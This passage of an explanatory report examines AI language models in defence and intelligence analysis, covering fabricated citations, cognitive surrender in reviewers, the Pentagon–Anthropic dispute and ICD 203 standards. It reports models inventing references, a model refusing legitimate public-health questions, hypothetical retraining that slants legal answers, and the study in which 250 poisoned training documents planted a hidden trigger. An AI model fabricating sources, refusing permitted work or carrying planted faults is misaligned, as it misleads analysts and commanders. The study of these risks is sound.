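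The 2025 experiment also found that GPT-4o fabricated more on specialised or less prominent topics. A plausible reason is that a model's training text may contain a famous paper's title and authors thousands of times, but an obscure paper's only once or twice. Defence analysis is full of obscure topics, such as how a particular missile seeker responds to a particular decoy. But one experiment on mental health with an old model can't show how large the effect would be in defence analysis. A search tool might reduce the effect by finding the single relevant paper on the seeker, or increase it by finding nothing because the paper is secret.

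Specialised topics are harder for reviewers too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model fabricates 5% of its references on deterrence theory and 30% on missile seekers, and that a reviewer recognises 80% of the fakes on deterrence but only 20% of those on seekers. Fakes that survive the review would make up 1% of the original references on deterrence and 24% of those on seekers. The model's fabrication rate is six times as high on seekers, but the share of fakes that get through is 24 times as high.

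### Checking a few footnotes at random

Someone who opened 20 of ENISA's 492 footnotes at random would have had about a 67% chance of finding at least one of the 26 bad ones. The first footnote has a 466 in 492 chance of being sound. If it is, the next has a 465 in 491 chance, and so on. Multiplying 20 of these fractions gives a 33% chance of missing every bad footnote. For South Africa's draft, opening ten of the 67 sources at random would have given about a 64% chance of finding at least one of the six fakes. At two minutes per source, the check takes 40 minutes for ENISA and 20 for South Africa.

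Several reviewers are more likely than one to find a bad footnote. If three people had each checked their own random sample of 20 footnotes from ENISA's report, the chance of all three finding nothing would have been under 4%. But a reviewer who knows there are two others may leave the checking to them. One person would need to check about 53 footnotes from ENISA's report, or 26 from South Africa's, to have a 95% chance of finding a bad one. If only one of ENISA's 492 footnotes were bad, 20 random checks would find it about 4% of the time.

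A simple program can check whether every source exists, though, so nobody needs to sample. It can try all 492 links in minutes and look up paper titles in library databases, so a person only has to examine the failures. Publishers already screen references on a large scale, and George suggests that governments require a similar audit before they publish research. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that even NeurIPS reviewers have let fabricated citations through. The researchers in the article therefore want automated checks before peer review starts.

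References should be checked by looking them up in a database rather than by asking a chatbot. The Decoder reports that commercial language models do poorly at catching their own reference problems, and it mentions CiteAudit, an open-source checking system. Software that detects AI-written text doesn't help much either, because people can also invent references and models can give correct ones.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

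ENISA's critics found 26 wrong footnotes. The count doesn't show whether the other 466 support the sentences they are attached to.

One passage in the corrected version shows how much harder that is to judge. It describes a campaign called ClearFake, in which hackers used compromised websites to spread malware, "resulting in 9 300 confirmed infections". The web address of the news article cited in the footnote refers to 9,300 infected sites, but many readers would take the passage to mean 9,300 infected computers. One infected site can expose thousands of visitors or none. The address also dates the article to March 2025, while the passage is about attacks "from Q2 2025", a quarter that began in April. A person could easily have made both mistakes without AI. An automated link check would pass the footnote, because the link leads to a real article about the right campaign.

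A student who knows nothing about the subject can discover that a source doesn't exist, but checking whether a real source supports a claim requires reading it, understanding it and deciding how large a discrepancy matters. The port study could cite a genuine trial for its kill probability of 0.7, and only a reader who knows about the decoys would ask whether the trial included any.

Checking ENISA's report this way would take 82 hours at ten minutes a footnote. RAND's test showed that software can't yet do this reliably, and a human reviewer may be less suspicious of a reference with a working link than of one with no link.

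A real source can also rest on a fabricated one. An analyst who cites a medical paper on blast injuries may check that the paper exists and contains the claim, but not notice that the source it cites for the claim does not exist. To catch this, a reviewer has to check the paper's own references, and few people have time for that.

The scandals so far have mostly involved fabricated references, which are the easiest kind of error to find. Real references that don't support the claims they are cited for may well be more common, since few people are in a position to notice them.

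### What people do when the AI is wrong

Reviewers may miss an error even when they could work out the right answer in their heads. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint from the Wharton School, studied this in three experiments. Participants solved seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. To give an invented example, if three crews take three minutes to load three launchers, how long do 30 crews take to load 30? The answer is three minutes, though 30 is tempting.

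Some participants could consult a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random and with a short explanation each time. The first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory:

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

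People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer about 80% of the time. They were also more confident in their answers than people without access (77% against 65%), although the chatbot had been wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave call this adoption of an AI's answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

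The 80% probably exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach unaided. A participant who would have written "30 minutes" anyway counts as having followed the AI, and 54% of the answers in the group without a chatbot were wrong. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, though it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If they did as well on those as the group without a chatbot, they scored only about 19% on the puzzles where they consulted it and it was wrong.

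Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes a real study but gets its main finding wrong, which no reference checker would detect. It reports that the Wharton researchers found people relying on AI "even when they know it's wrong". But the participants' confidence didn't clearly fall as the number of wrong answers rose, and in the third experiment they were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. This suggests that they mostly hadn't noticed the errors.

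In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, with 450 participants, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the control group rejected 20.0%.

Across the three experiments, participants who received a wrong answer rejected it and found the right one in 19.7% of cases. The figure was 37.1% with money and feedback, and 6.2% with the 30-second limit. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer, which explains part of the drop. Intelligence staff in a crisis work to short deadlines, usually without such feedback.

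Intelligence analysts might be more careful than laboratory and online volunteers, because they are trained to question sources and a serious mistake can ruin their careers. However, the puzzles need no outside information, while an analyst has to find and open a report to check a salvo figure. A working tool is also wrong less often than this chatbot, so analysts have less reason to stay alert. It is hard to say whether they would do better or worse than the volunteers.

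There is much less evidence from people closer to military work. The trial by CAE and Dstl had ten participants without military experience, and the planner who deferred to Donovan is a single anecdote. An agency could run a simple test by giving two groups of working analysts the same draft with ten planted errors, telling only one group that a model wrote it, and counting the errors each group finds.

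### Ways to make people check

Shaw and Nave's third experiment is encouraging because a few dollars and a line of feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers. But they introduced the two together, so nobody can tell which of them worked. Paying analysts for each error they catch would be easy, but giving them feedback would be difficult because an analyst who accepts the wrong salvo size may not learn of it for years, if ever.

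A staff could provide the feedback by inserting a few false citations into drafts, recording which ones reviewers catch, and telling them the same day what they missed. Airports do something similar with baggage screeners, adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary luggage. The staff would need a dependable way to remove every planted citation before the report goes out.

Another option is to make checks compulsory. If reviewers have to put the supporting passage next to each important claim, they could easily evade the requirement by asking a model to fill in the passages, so the software would have to confirm that each passage appears in the source. The Wharton experiments tested neither compulsory checks nor training, so the case for them rests more on common sense than on measurements.

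Teaching people when to trust a model is also hard. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article published by the US Army War College, contrasts language models with software that identifies enemy vehicles. Operators can in principle verify an identification and retrain faulty software. Trainees can therefore learn how often the software is right and adjust their trust in it. Analysts who practise on a language model's assessments of an adversary's intentions can't measure its accuracy in the same way.

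### Whether analysts will lose the skill

Another worry is that analysts who rely on models for years will lose the ability to check their output. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) discussed this in Foreign Affairs on 20 August 2026. CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) says her essay examines how growing use of AI could affect military decision-making and human judgement, in training as well as operations. Officers develop judgement by doing the work badly at first, so a lieutenant who has never written a poor assessment and had a major criticise it in detail may not know what to look for in one written by a model.

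Military writers elsewhere have similar concerns. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, calls "intellectual dependency" the most significant threat AI poses to defence, and predicts a slow loss of the ability to question and reason independently rather than a sudden disaster. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads NATO's Allied Command Transformation, told Defense One that people who use AI more will use their brains "in a different way" and need to stay able to critique what it shows them. A former senior US military official told Defense One that the Pentagon is deploying the models so urgently that measures to keep users sharp may not be in place.

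Hoffman (2026), in *AI and Critical Thinking*, thinks students who use generative AI heavily at university could already have what he calls "flabby thinking" by the time they join as officers. He cites a study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University that linked chatbot use to less critical reflection, and a small MIT study with similar results, but says more research is needed. If he is right, restricting AI at staff colleges would come too late for many officers.

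The best evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who repeatedly relied on AI during endoscopies seemed to get worse at them without it. Looking for a growth on a screen is a narrow task that a doctor repeats many times a week, so a decline shows up quickly in the figures. Nobody keeps comparable figures for the quality of an officer's judgement, so a decline there could go unnoticed for years.

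The argument also has weak points. People lose skills whenever a tool takes over a task, and some of those skills, such as doing long division by hand, are rarely missed. A model that drafts the routine parts could leave more time for the judgements that matter. Hoffman himself expects models to help commanders by pointing out outdated assumptions and challenging the consensus where juniors defer to rank. Analysts still get practice if they write down their own judgement before asking a model to criticise it, but they get very little if they start from the model's answer.

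Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* makes the related point that systems which relieve overloaded staff also encourage them to hand over too much of their judgement. An armed force could test for this by having each analyst assess an old case without a model once a year, then having graders compare the results without knowing which year each assessment was written. Lower scores after five years would support Probasco's concern, although new recruits would have to be compared separately from people who learned the job before 2023.

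If analysts became less skilled, the checks that software can't make, such as judging whether a missile trial was realistic, would suffer most, because a program could still find dead links.

### Why outsiders can't check secret reports

The German researchers, the journalists and the Australian academics had no stake in the result, and they didn't need anyone's permission to read the whole document, look up the sources or publish what they found. Few people can do any of these things with a classified assessment.

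A fabricated reference is more likely to be caught when a report has more readers. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance of looking up a given fabricated reference. At least one reader is almost certain to look it up if a public report has 1,000 readers, but the chance is only about 18% if a secret report has 20. Those 20 may also share the author's assumptions, work to the same deadline and use the same model.

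Readers with security clearance can't always check a suspicious reference either. News24 could easily test its suspicions about South Africa's policy because journal editors could say whether they had published an article. But an intelligence analyst who phones a foreign professor about a paper on missile seekers may reveal what the agency is interested in.

A government's own secret reports usually have serial numbers and sit in archives it controls, so a program could check every citation in a draft against the register. This would catch invented report numbers more reliably than a web search catches invented papers. But a reviewer who isn't cleared to read a cited report still can't check whether it supports the claim.

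George points out that an appeals court can undo a ruling based on non-existent cases, while a threat assessment that somebody acts on in real time has no such check. That is slightly too strong, since colleagues and inspectors general can still catch a mistake. But an agency that finds six invented sources in a secret study can correct them without announcing it, so we can learn little from the public record about how often this happens.

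Outsiders could still roughly estimate how common fabricated references are from defence studies that aren't secret. Staff-college theses, laboratory reports and many reports to Congress are public and have footnotes. Anyone could run a reference checker over a few thousand of them from before and after December 2025, when GenAI.mil opened, and compare the share of cited sources that don't exist.

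## Who controls the model behind the analysis

A program can check that a reference exists, but it can't show why a model cited that source instead of others or refused to answer a question. The company that trained the model and the ministry that bought it decide this between them. In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, went to court after a dispute over what the military could do with a model. The case produced unusually detailed public evidence of how much each side controls.

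### The strategy of January 2026

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) on 9 January. Most of it is about speed. Staff should get the newest models within 30 days of public release, and a new board can waive internal rules that get in the way, including rules on testing. The strategy is open about the trade-off: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intended.)

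Two of its orders affect analysis directly. One bans models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and gives the Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. The other gives officials 180 days to add an "any lawful use" term to every contract for AI services, so that suppliers can't forbid uses the law allows.

A benchmark for objectivity is sensible, because a commander needs to hear about the 29% chance that three batteries won't be enough, even if others dislike that finding. Testers can look up how many interceptors a battery holds, but somebody has to decide the right answer when the question is whether a blockade would be lawful. The strategy gives that job to an office inside the department whose policies the model may have to assess.

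The department missed the July deadline for the first demonstrations of the strategy's main projects, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

### The dispute over permitted uses

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

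In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of its models. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Designating the company would treat it as a danger to national security, while using the Act would treat it as essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the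 designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, also wrote the memo that justified the designation. In it, he called Anthropic hostile. Two days after the memo's date, he emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon still had a reasonable worry, because a staff that relies on a model needs to know that the model will answer and that the company won't object halfway through an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them for permission to make an exception to one of the two limits. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter a critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier means no harm.

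In 2025 the general commercial version of Claude also refused some legitimate questions from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The staff could at least see that the model had refused, but they might never have noticed if it had given them a slightly slanted summary instead.

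### Where the case stands

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on the first designation. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, and that the law was about covert sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement over a contract.

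On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the second law as requiring no bad intent. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought it required malice. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic met the legal definition of a risk, but this is almost certainly an error, because that view would have given her little reason to dissent.

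Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, an injunction blocks the first designation, but the second remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts. Neither case concerned whether Claude's analysis was accurate or slanted.

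### What each of them can change

A supplier has the most influence over a model before delivering it. The supplier chooses the training text, then uses further training to shape which requests the model refuses, which sources it treats as credible and how it expresses doubt.

A supplier may have very little control over a model after delivering it. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that once Claude Gov is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company can't see users' questions, alter the model or switch it off. The model stays the same until somebody replaces it with a newly trained one. Anthropic's usage terms are only a contract, so the company can't enforce them technically either. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this evidence, but the government didn't rebut it. The evidence also fits a Defense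 One report that Anthropic's officials learned only afterwards that the military had used their tools to plan the 3 January raid into Venezuela.

Michael's statements changed in the same direction. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. The appeals court considered that risk sufficient. The majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain operations even if the company has no access afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

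That reasoning applies to every supplier. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Lin recorded the government's concession that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. If another company replaces Anthropic, the analyst will depend on that company's training choices instead and won't be able to inspect them any better.

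A ministry can change a model's analysis a great deal without retraining the model. It writes the standing instructions that the model receives before each question and decides which documents and websites the model can search. If officials remove last year's threat estimate from those documents, the salvo figure in the port study may change just as it would after retraining. The ministry also decides which versions of the model to accept, and can ask a supplier for a different one.

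Political leaders can decide which companies the government pays, even though they can't edit the models themselves. Kane and Chaudhry describe a presidential memorandum of 5 June that requires the government to end contracts with companies that limit what the department can do with their technology. A supplier that saw what happened to Anthropic might make its next model more agreeable without being asked. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. However, there is no evidence that any company has changed a model for this reason.

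Testing ought to catch unwanted changes. Ramasamy said that the department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it, by comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. The government relied on his description in its arguments. Kane and Chaudhry are much less confident in the department's testing. They write that Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office by about half in May 2025, that the department relies on suppliers' own benchmarks, and that the number of companies on its most secret networks has risen from one to eight without a matching increase in testing. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. Both accounts could be true, since a version can pass tests that don't cover the subject an analyst is studying.

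Rare faults are particularly hard to find. If a model gives slanted answers to one question in 10,000, perhaps only those about one island, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions has about a 90% chance of including none of the affected questions.

### The answer about a second strike

Straight Arrow News' *The military's new AI says 'hypothetical' boat strike scenario 'unambiguously illegal'* describes a Reddit post about GenAI.mil from the day the chatbot opened in December 2025. If the post is genuine, a user asked the chatbot to imagine a commander who orders a missile strike on a boat suspected of carrying drugs, then orders a second to kill two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The chatbot replied that the second order was "unambiguously illegal" and that a service member would have to disobey it.

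The scenario closely resembled a real American strike on 2 September 2025. Hegseth denied ordering the second strike and said an admiral had ordered it. The evidence for the chatbot's answer is an image on Reddit and one anonymous military source, who tried a similar prompt and got a similar reply. The Pentagon didn't respond to the news site's questions.

The chatbot's answer has a basis in the department's own Law of War Manual, which uses an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. But the prompt made the question easy by stating that the commander's purpose was to kill the survivors. In a real case, investigators have to establish what the commander knew and intended, and they can't learn that from the chatbot's answer to a hypothetical.

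Nobody has shown that the department or Google, whose Gemini model ran the platform at the time, changed the answer afterwards. But suppose a ministry had such an answer trained away, and the model now replied: "The legality of a second strike depends on the circumstances. Consult your legal adviser." This reply is accurate, and an analyst might well take it for prudence, but the analyst would no longer learn that the department's manual addresses this very case. If a minister tells a military lawyer to withdraw an opinion, the lawyer can object, resign or testify, but a retrained model gives every user the new answer, and users can't see that it replaced another.

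A supplier's values could also bias the analysis in the opposite direction. A company that disapproved of the strikes could train its model to call any second strike on a boat illegal, even if the crew were still firing. The analyst would then have a confident legal conclusion that came from the company's opinion of the policy. There is no evidence that any supplier has done this. The strategy's ban on ideological tuning would be justified in such a case, but a minister could also use the ban to get rid of a correct answer by calling it ideological.

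When a new version of a model changes an answer, a useful test is whether the new answer is closer to the sources than the old one. A ministry could keep 200 legal questions, have military lawyers from several countries agree on the answers, and put the questions to every new version. Suppose 15 answers change and 13 of those become more permissive. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. That wouldn't prove that anyone had interfered, because the new answers might follow the manual more closely than the old ones. The lawyers could check this by comparing the 15 changed answers with the sources.

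### Five analysts and one model

A slanted or mistaken model does more harm when everyone uses it. Suppose five analysts each judge whether a salvo of 40 missiles is the most the adversary can fire, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong in about 0.9% of cases. If all five repeat the answer of one model with the same error rate, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, nearly 12 times as often.

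| Analysts who repeat the model's answer | How often the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| Two | 2.8% |
| Three, four or five | 10% |

Once three of the five use the model, the other two can't change the result of a vote. They can still warn a commander who sees dissenting views as well as the majority view, because when the model is wrong there is a 99% chance that at least one of them disagrees with it.

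Agreement among analysts is also much weaker evidence when they all copy the same model. If five analysts work independently and each is wrong one time in ten, all five will be wrong in about one in 100,000 cases, so a unanimous answer is very strong evidence. If they all copy a model with the same error rate, they will always agree, and they will all be wrong one time in ten.

Human analysts aren't fully independent either, as the 2002 estimate on Iraq showed. If half of each analyst's errors came from a source that all five shared, the majority would be wrong about 5% of the time, even without a model. A model with a 5% error rate would be more reliable than any one of these analysts, but it would need an error rate below 0.9% to do better than the majority of five independent analysts.

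Analysts who use language models can come to think alike even if they don't copy text. Defense One describes a March 2026 paper arguing that the models make their users think more alike by reinforcing "dominant styles" and pushing other ways of reasoning aside. The site calls it an Air Force Research Laboratory paper, although co-author Morteza Dehghani is a professor at the University of Southern California. He sees two dangers for the military: readers lose clues about who wrote a text, which help them judge it, and experienced analysts may stop using the hunches and indirect reasoning that help them spot rare exceptions.

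This is plausible, but Defense One gives no measurement of the effect on analysts. Armed forces also want some uniformity, which is why they have standard formats, and a hunch can be wrong. The most important question for the port is whether anybody still thinks of decoys. An agency could test this by asking two groups, one with a model and one without, to suggest explanations for the same puzzling evidence, and counting how many different explanations each group produces.

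### Text that an adversary plants

An adversary may be able to mislead all five analysts by influencing the model alone. It can publish text that developers later collect for training, or pages that the model finds when it searches the web. Text in the training data can affect answers long after the original page has gone. A page meant for web searches affects an answer only if a search returns it, and a good log will record that it did.

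The best-known measurement of the first route comes from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In October 2025 they reported that 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden fault, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The attack worked on the larger model even though the planted documents were a far smaller share of its training text, which was more than 20 times as large. But the fault was crude, and only made the model produce gibberish when it read a particular phrase. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model quietly lower a salvo figure, or that the attack works on the much larger models that armed forces buy.

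Estimates of how often chatbots repeat planted stories vary. In March 2025 NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about false stories spread by Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites. The chatbots repeated the stories about 33% of the time. A study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that August found that four chatbots repeated Russian disinformation in 5% of their answers and cited the network's sites in 8%. The two tests used different questions, so their rates aren't directly comparable, and companies have since replaced most of the models.

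The Harvard journal's study is more useful for defence analysis because it suggests when the problem arises. The chatbots mostly cited the network on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. A few false articles about the war in Ukraine have little effect among thousands of good ones. But an adversary could easily have written every public page about the number of launchers at a particular base, since there may be only two.

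### Four ways to reduce the dependence

A government could build its own model, which would let it control the training text, the timing of updates and who sees analysts' questions. Public institutions can build language models, as two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre did with Apertus, released in September 2025 with public training data and methods. But Apertus isn't a military model, and it is less capable than the best commercial ones. Keeping up with those would take a great deal of computing power and engineers who can earn far more at private companies. France has chosen a cheaper option, a framework agreement between its armed forces ministry and the French company Mistral.

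National ownership removes a foreign supplier's influence but makes political influence easier. A minister who disliked the answer about the second strike would no longer need to persuade a company to change it. A national model would therefore need an independent body to test it, preferably one that reports to the legislature.

A ministry can also download a model that its developer has published and run it on its own computers. The Chinese researchers behind ChatBIT did this with Meta's LLaMA. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but that did not stop them, and the company could not take the model back. The researchers also inherited whatever Meta had put into the training. Political control is a separate problem in China, where rules from 2023 require AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". A military model built on one of those services could inherit its restrictions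 on discussing Taiwan. There is little public evidence of whether China's military analysts use such models for finished assessments.

Using several suppliers is easier, and the Pentagon has already started. It protects analysts if one company withdraws, goes bankrupt or delivers a bad version. But it requires more testing. If each of the eight companies replaced its model four times a year, testers would face a new version about every 11 days. The models are also less independent than the number of companies suggests, because the companies train them on much of the same text, and a planted page can reach all eight. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one widely used set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

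The third possibility is to fix the version of the model for each study and log what it does. An inquiry into the port could then put the same question to the same version two years later, and see which pages it had retrieved the first time. The log has to include the original answer, since a second run may differ. This should be technically simple for a model like Claude Gov, which doesn't change after delivery. But the department would need computers to keep old versions running, and the log would record everything an intelligence staff wanted to know, which would make it valuable to foreign spies. A fixed version also misses recent events and improvements, and it can still be consistently wrong. The strategy's 30-day rule works against keeping old versions, but the department could offer a new version for everyday work while a study in progress stays on the old one.

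Only people who work without a model can give a view that is independent of all the models. If two analysts spent two weeks on a competing assessment of each of the year's ten most important studies, the work would take 40 person-weeks, or roughly one full-time post, which is very little for a defence ministry. The main obstacle is time, because a commander who needs an answer this afternoon can't wait two weeks. The ministry would also need analysts who still know how to do the work unaided, and they would have to start from the original sources, since any summary might have come from the same model.

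A competing team can also be biased. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, write its own assessment of the Soviet Union's strategic aims. The organisers chose people with hawkish views, and the group greatly overestimated several Soviet weapons programmes. For the port, it would be better to pick the two analysts before anyone has seen the model's answer. It would also be better to give the commander both assessments instead of a merged one, so that a disagreement about the 40 missiles stays visible.

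## Who answers for an AI-written assessment

The commander who acts on an assessment usually sees only the finished page, whichever company trained the model. American intelligence agencies share a set of standards for that page, Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, traces it to a law that Congress passed in 2004, after the failed estimate on Iraq's weapons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the directive as *Analytic Standards* (2015). The office approved it again in June 2023, according to the government's *IC Analytic Standards* page, but the text doesn't mention AI.

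### The directive applied to a model's draft

Suppose an analyst asks a model about a missile brigade near the port, and the model returns this draft (everything in it is invented):

> The adversary will likely move its coastal missile brigade within range of the port by 30 June. Satellite images from 3 June show 20 launchers leaving their base, and an intercepted message from 5 June refers to "the summer position" on the coast. Each launcher carries two missiles, so the brigade could fire a salvo of 40. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because two independent sources support it. The brigade may instead be travelling to its annual exercise, but we consider this unlikely because the exercise normally takes place in September. If the launchers return to base by 15 June, we will revise our judgement. This assessment is consistent with the one we issued in May.

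The fifth of ICD 203's five standards consists of nine "tradecraft" standards, numbered in the table. The right-hand column shows what someone might learn from the cited sources, the tool's log or later events.

| Standard | On the page | Off the page |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Considers another explanation | The analyst had asked when the brigade would attack, not whether it would |
| Independent of politics | Recommends no policy | Whether anyone reworded the question until the answer suited a policy |
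| Timely | Gives a date to act by | When the commander received it |
| Uses all available sources | Names two | The search returned one of 31 intercepts about the brigade |
| 1. Source quality | Gives type and date | The image report identifies only 14 of the 20 vehicles as launchers |
| 2. Uncertainty | "Likely", "moderate confidence" and a reason | The tool's standing instructions supplied the word "moderate" |
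| 3. Facts kept apart from judgements | Mostly | No document gives September for the exercise |
| 4. Alternatives | One, with a sign to watch for | The instructions required exactly one |
| 5. Relevance | Concerns the port | Whether the commander needed this answer |
| 6. Logic | 20 × 2 = 40 | The two sources aren't independent |
| 7. Change or consistency | Matches May's assessment | The model had read May's assessment first |
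| 8. Accuracy | Nothing yet | Where the brigade is on 30 June |
| 9. Visual information | No map | Whether the commander needed one |

Someone who read only the draft would find little wrong with it except the missing map. It even follows the directive's rule against combining a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. A model can meet every requirement of this kind because each concerns what the text contains.

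Someone who opened the two sources would also find that fourteen launchers can fire 28 missiles, not 40, and that the image report takes the launchers' direction of travel from the intercepted message. If the adversary sent that message to deceive, both sources are misleading in the same way. A reviewer needs the log to find the other 30 intercepts and the loaded question, because the cited sources don't show them.

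McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst, worked out what a tool would have to do to meet just two of the nine, those on separating facts from judgements and on alternatives. It would need to cite documents that the analyst can open, mark which words come directly from them, and leave out descriptive labels unless asked. In his example, a surveillance team reports that a driver went through stop lights and the wrong way down a one-way street. A summary that says only that he drove "evasively" replaces those facts with an interpretation. Similarly, "leaving their base" describes what the images show, while "deploying" implies a purpose.

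ICD 203 also requires each agency to evaluate its finished reports against the standards. In a blog post, van Gelder (2019) asked whether the rating scale used for this is reliable (whether two raters would agree) and valid (whether a higher score means better analysis). Both questions matter more now that anyone can paste the rating criteria into a model's instructions. If raters see only the finished report, an agency's average score could rise without any improvement in its analysis.

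### What "likely" means when a model writes it

ICD 203 assigns a probability range to each expression of likelihood. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "likely" 55% to 80%, and "very likely" 80% to 95%. (Britain's official scale differs slightly and ends "likely" at about 75%.) The port study's 29% chance of more than four hits would therefore be described as "unlikely", which could worry a commander less than the number would.

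A model may write "likely" without having estimated a probability between 55% and 80%. After "The adversary will", it might give "likely" a 90% probability of being the next word, because intelligence reports often continue that way. That 90% measures only how probable the word is in that sentence, and the brigade's chance of moving could be 10% or 95%. The evidence may still affect which word the model produces, and some models may use it well, but nobody can tell from the word alone.

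People also use vague words for probability. In 1951 American intelligence officials agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", and one of them, Sherman Kent, later found that his colleagues had meant anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Kent could ask them what they meant, but a model's answer to that question may be unrelated to how it chose the word.

A staff can run two quick tests on the word "likely" without waiting to see what happens. First, it can give the model the same question and documents 20 times. If half the answers say "roughly even chance" instead, the word in the report was partly luck. Second, it can remove the main evidence, the intercept, and ask again. If the model still writes "likely", the intercept probably had little to do with the choice.

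To check whether "likely" is accurate, the staff has to score forecasts with deadlines, such as the ones about ship movements. Suppose the model calls 100 events "likely" and 45 of them occur. If such events happened at least 55% of the time, the chance of seeing 45 or fewer would be about 3% at most, so the model is probably overconfident.

If the model gives percentages, the staff can score them with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A lower score is better. A model that forecasts 70% every time scores 0.21 if 70% of the events happen, but 0.33 if only 40% do. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, so in the second case the commander would have done better to assume even odds than to use the model's forecasts.

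Scoring also works for human analysts. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes published scores for 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts did very well, and their main fault was underconfidence. A ministry should give a model and its analysts the same questions, since a model could score better by getting easier ones. Someone other than the analysts should choose the questions in advance. ICD 203 already tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and a league table would make avoiding them more tempting.

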